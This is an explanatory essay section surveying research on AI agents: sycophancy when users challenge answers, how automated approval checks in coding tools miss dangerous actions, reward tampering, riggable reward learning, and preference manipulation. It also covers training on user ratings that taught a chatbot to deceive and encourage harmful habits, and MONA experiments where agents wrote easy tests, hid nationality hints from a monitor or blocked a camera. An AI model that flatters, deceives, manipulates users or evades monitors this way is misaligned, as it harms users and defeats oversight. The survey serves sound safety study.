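Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the loss from giving instructions in pieces varied widely with the model and the task. A model that did better with complete instructions didn't necessarily handle them better in pieces. When they replayed finished conversations with the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged", the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

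Particular replies mattered more. In 64% of 237 conversations that had gone badly, replacing one of the model's replies improved the result. Li and colleagues tried about six replies per conversation, so some of the improvements may be due to chance. Still, an agent may do better if its harness removes the agent's discarded guesses but keeps the user's messages.

Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) taught small models to wait or ask for a missing detail until they had enough information. On maths problems given in pieces, the models then reached 92% to 100% of the score they had originally achieved with all the information in one message. A first round of training on examples made them wait too long, and a second round corrected this. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also argues that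 models can do these tasks, and that they do worse over several messages because they fail to understand what the user intends.

### When the user asks "Are you sure?"

Sometimes a user questions the agent's work without giving it new information. In the agent tests in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking only "Are you sure?" led models to change 4% to 11% of their answers. When the user made a false claim, models abandoned 13% to 27.5% of the judgments they had initially got right.

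Changing an answer is useful if the first one was wrong, but challenges repair fewer answers than one might hope. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 42% of the time when challenged. They corrected a wrong answer only about 13% of the time. If such a model starts out right 80% of the time, challenging every answer would leave it right at most about 49% of the time:

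0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.13 ≈ 0.49

At these rates, a challenge helps on average only if the model is right less than about a quarter of the time. *Not One Belief* (2026) found a similar imbalance on short factual questions, where empty challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones but didn't fix answers that were already wrong.

Larger models differ in how they respond to challenges. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed challenges to eleven leading models about 760,000 times. One model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. Counting changed answers would treat the two alike. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model to stand firm may also make it worse at accepting real evidence.

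In the correction formula, a bare "Are you sure?" is a very noisy reading, so the agent should respond to it only weakly, as it should to a reading that arrives late. The agent must also distinguish doubts about facts from statements of preference. If a traveller doubts that the flight lands before noon, the agent can check the booking and keep it if it does. If the traveller says they would rather land at ten, the agent should take their word for it, because they are the authority on what they want.

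### Choosing which questions to ask

Approving plans seems a better use of people's attention than approving commands, because they reject plans far more often. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether they would notice a dangerous plan. The agent also makes its plan before learning most of the facts, so approving the plan can't replace every later question.

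An agent could also ask only before actions that can't be undone. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API, which lets other companies build on its models, were irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask about once every 125 actions. However, Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where people can undo many mistakes. An agent that books travel or sends emails would have to ask more often. It would also need to recognise which steps are irreversible, including those that look routine.

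Automated checks can cover the actions nobody has time to read. The check in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text it has read, so neither can lead the check to approve an action. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real use. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes.

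Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has a similar system. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak say that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of conversations have at least one interruption. Cursor's check can open files, so it can judge a script by its contents, but this also exposes it to any hostile text in those files. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it misses.

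A check can also filter which actions a person sees. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous, and a check blocks 89% of those and 0.4% of the rest. It would stop about nine dangerous actions and four harmless ones. A person reviewing only the blocked actions would see about 13 prompts instead of 1,000, and would have good reason to refuse most of them. People might read such prompts more carefully, but none of these studies tested that. After a block, Claude Code normally lets the agent look for a safer route first, and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

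Checking one action at a time can miss goal drift, because each step may look reasonable on its own. A check at the end can find it, but by then the agent has wasted much of its work. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes training a separate agent to watch for drift and correct it during the run.

Automated checks and supervising agents, like replanning triggers, can miss a wrong guess about something the user never specified, unless one of the agents notices the gap and asks.

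## Does frequent feedback teach a system to influence the people who give it?

An agent that asks people what they want may also affect their answers. For example, it might persuade someone to prefer a colder room, which a thermostat can't do. MPC doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the controller's actions can't change its target.

Suppose a user wants a hotel near the Boston office, and the first one the agent finds is 10 minutes' walk too far away. The agent can search for a closer hotel or talk the user into a longer walk. Let u be the minutes it saves by searching and v the extra minutes it persuades the user to accept, and suppose it minimises

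(10 − u − v)² + u² + cv²

The first term measures the user's remaining dissatisfaction, the second the effort of searching, and the third the effort of persuasion. If persuasion is impossible, the agent saves 5 minutes and leaves the user 5 minutes short of what they wanted. If persuasion takes a tenth as much effort as searching (c = 0.1), the agent saves only 0.8 minutes and persuades the user to accept another 8.3. The user's dissatisfaction falls from 5 minutes to 0.8, although the hotel is over four minutes further away.

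An agent has an incentive to influence the people who give it feedback when its planner, or the process that trains it, counts their later approval as success and the agent's earlier actions can affect that approval. Frequent feedback doesn't create this incentive by itself. For example, an agent can ask a user about hotels every day and use each answer only to choose its next action.

### Changing the record and changing the person

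An agent can get a better rating without doing better work. It can alter the record, for example by changing two stars to five, or it can persuade the user to think more highly of the work. Access controls and logs can protect a stored rating, but they don't protect against persuasion, because then the user really did give five stars.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that interfere with the process that produces their reward. An agent might rewrite the program that calculates the reward, influence the feedback that trains this program, or falsify the information the program receives.

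In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward settings mistakenly favour rocks. Visiting the user corrects the settings, but the agent can also change them by standing on certain squares. An agent that maximises its total reward changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both.

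One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward settings, so that changing them earns no extra reward. But an agent that foresees a correction may still avoid the user, because the correction would stop it collecting rocks later. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe an agent that plans as if its current goal will last, and adopts the new goal if the user changes it. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds. An MPC controller behaves similarly if each plan treats the latest target as permanent.

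The guarantee assumes that the reward settings affect nothing except the agent's own choices. This can be true when the settings are numbers in a computer, but when they are a person's opinions, they also affect what that person does. If an agent's current goal is to find a comfortable hotel, persuading the user to care less about money could get it a bigger budget. The agent then has a reason to change the user's mind, even though it judges the result by its current goal.

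### Learning processes that an agent can rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider agents that learn their goal while they pursue it. They call a learning process unriggable if the agent's behaviour can't change, on average, which goal it learns:

Σ P(h | π) × E[R | h] is the same for every policy π

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and sees, and E[R | h] is the average reward function that the process learns from that history. The condition must hold from every point in the history. The agent can still learn a lot, but it can't expect to shift the result in a direction it prefers.

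A stronger condition is that the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process that meets this condition uninfluenceable. They illustrate the difference with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent they ask recommends.

| What the child knows about the parents | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of process |
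|---|---|---|
| They agree, but either career is equally likely | None, because both parents give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | The odds are even, but the answers may differ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The child chooses a career by choosing a parent | Riggable |

In the last case, suppose that success is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker and 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. The child then asks the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so lost the child 1 point whichever career the child wants, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1.

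An unriggable process can also go wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent wants its own side to win. Before the flip, it can choose to want the other side to win instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will switch goals, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

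An agent may even avoid learning its goal. In one simulation, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but it gave each career equal weight until it asked. It never asked, and went directly to the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 points. This choice was worth −0.1 under the goal it would have learned from either parent, while going directly to the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9. A travel agent program could put off a question whose answer would make its task harder. If it served a couple who disagreed about hotels, it could ask whichever partner was easier to please.

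Armstrong and colleagues suggest tying the agent's goal to what people would have said if the agent had behaved in some fixed, harmless way. For example, the goal might be whatever someone would have written in a letter if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could forge a letter, but it would learn nothing from the forgery about what the person would have written. This method requires the agent to predict that answer correctly. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent that cannot influence its goal may still seek information in unwelcome ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the user.

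Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, which is awkward for anyone who wants people to keep correcting an agent. But an agent will rig the process only if it can find a way and its planning or training rewards the result.

### When people's wishes really change

Ignoring the agent's influence on a person isn't always right, because some influence is welcome, as when a language teacher gives a student a taste for poetry. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which version of a person an AI should satisfy when that person's wishes change. In their model, each state of mind has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

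In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates doing nothing at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more of them at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, where each rating reflects his views at the time.

| Steps the AI plans for | Total if it does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
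|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the AI does better by changing Bob. A longer prediction horizon, which stabilised the doubling example, makes manipulation worthwhile here.

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of influencing Diana but not Bob, but no rule based only on the numbers can treat the two cases differently.

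They compare eight rules for what an AI should maximise:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to change the person, as with Bob |
| The person at the end | The AI can ignore all their earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Early wishes can become permanent |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
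| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | There may be nothing useful the AI can do |
| The person now, considering only the next step | Quick forms of influence still pay |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Someone has to decide which version is right |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may end up worse off than without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

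Carroll and colleagues conclude that each rule either allows undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious. Their examples are small and assume that the designer knows how the person's wishes will change, so they prove that these failures are possible but don't measure how common they are. More data about people's wishes wouldn't be enough to choose between the rules, because the rules fail in these examples even when the designer knows those wishes perfectly.

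Shortening the horizon helps with Bob but can hurt elsewhere. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click but makes users trust later recommendations less. A recommender that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans further may not.

### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talked to users simulated by other language models. After each round, further training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

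| Type of conversation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, change the subject or discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking | To play down the risks |
| A user asks a loaded political question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

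The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the first kind of conversation, Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. These users' background notes implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their habits while giving everyone else sound advice. A developer who checked a small random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

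Adding ordinary safety data to training didn't reduce the harm much, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Most of these conversations tested flattery or deception rather than changes in what people want. The political chatbot agreed with opinions its users already held, and the booking chatbot misled its users about a ticket. The smoking advice comes closest to testing such a change, because the chatbot influenced what undecided users did and so how they rated it later. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic, since the simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience. No conversation lasted more than two exchanges, so the results don't show whether more frequent feedback makes the problem worse.

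A related problem later appeared with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Small trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

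OpenAI had made several changes at once and thought they might have caused the problem together, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It is evidence that a model can become more flattering while users appear satisfied, but not that the model planned to change anyone's wishes.

### MONA: approval without later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive to set up rewards several steps ahead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier actions that led to it. An agent can therefore learn to lower a user's expectations in the morning to get a better rating in the evening. MONA trains each action separately:

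1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer, who can be a person or another model, scores its immediate result and how useful it seems for the rest of the task. The overseer doesn't wait to see what the action leads to.
3. Training makes actions with high scores more likely. Rewards from later steps don't count.
4. The agent takes its next action, and the process repeats.

In symbols, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises

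r(now) + expected sum of later rewards

while MONA maximises

r(now) + approval of the current action

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests. Under MONA, making the tests easier did not increase the first step's reward, because the reward for passing them counted only toward the second step.

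In the second task, the model summarised a loan application, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. MONA's model didn't do this, and performed about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

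The third task was a simple simulation in which the agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that they could push in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The method depends on the overseer ignoring later results. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the approval score depended on the result. The model again learned to hint at nationality. The overseer of a travel agent program should therefore judge a message by whether it seems helpful, not by whether the user later gave five stars.

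MONA also leaves an incentive to impress the overseer with the current action, so it can't prevent flattery within a single reply, which was the problem with GPT-4o. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining it with other methods. The theory shows that the training doesn't reward schemes that span several actions, but a model might still pursue one for some other reason.

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA probably wouldn't have learned it. This is a serious loss in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. In the programming task, where the reward was flawed, the agent trained with MONA earned less reward but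 produced better work. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it for future ones whose plans people might not understand.

### Approval as a terminal cost

MONA closely resembles an MPC controller that plans one step ahead and uses the overseer's approval in place of a terminal cost, though Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss MPC.

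The right approval score makes up for a short horizon, just as the right terminal cost does. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA learns the best policy if the approval score correctly measures how well the best possible agent could do from the next step onwards. If the score instead measures how well a human expert would do from there, MONA does at least as well as that expert.

A bad estimate causes similar problems in both. If an overseer in the doubling example estimated the future cost of an error as 0.5 times its square instead of 4.236 times, the error would grow by a third at every step, however often the overseer gave approval. A MONA agent therefore depends on its overseer's foresight as well as on frequent approval.

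Unlike a terminal cost, an overseer can change their mind under the agent's influence. It may help if the overseer isn't the user and doesn't read the agent's arguments for its actions. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain its choice before the overseer scores it can make undeserved approval easier to win.

A developer can also give the agent more foresight of its own by counting the rewards from the next few steps and then adding the overseer's approval. In the camera task, counting more steps made the agent better at getting boxes into the hole, especially when approval was unreliable, but also more likely to block the camera.

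### Holding people to their first answer

A developer might try to remove a system's incentive to influence people by asking them once what they want and ignoring any later change. This makes any mistake in the first answer permanent. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's wishes while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot then keeps encouraging that thinking, even though he might have come to question it.

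An AI with a fixed goal can also try to keep a person's preferences from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest by chance, it will try to revive that interest. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because by then the AI has kept him wanting the same thing.

Serving someone's original wishes can also make them miserable. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. The AI encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original wishes.

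In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should treat a person's preferences as developing over time, partly in response to the AI. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, which can conflict. A traveller may want to sleep late, need to reach Boston by noon, and think of themselves as someone who is never late for a meeting. They also cite evidence that wording affects preferences. In a well-known experiment, people liked a medical treatment better when they read how many patients survived than how many died, though the odds were the same.

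In control terms, Kanwal and Tran treat people's preferences as part of the state rather than as the target, so a designer has to consider how each action may change them. They want changes in preferences to be coherent, based on good information, protected from manipulation, and acceptable to the person on reflection. They also want people to keep the power to shape their own lives.

A system that can predict how its actions change people could also use those predictions to manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues answer a similar worry about their own model by pointing out that developers can already train systems to influence people, but that preventing unwanted influence is much harder.

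Developers would also have to decide which changes are acceptable. Approval on reflection isn't enough, because Bob may sincerely approve of having become a conspiracy theorist. Requiring good information helps distinguish his case from Diana's, since conspiracy theories mislead people and exercise has benefits. It helps less with matters of taste, such as whether an agent may teach a traveller to like expensive hotels.
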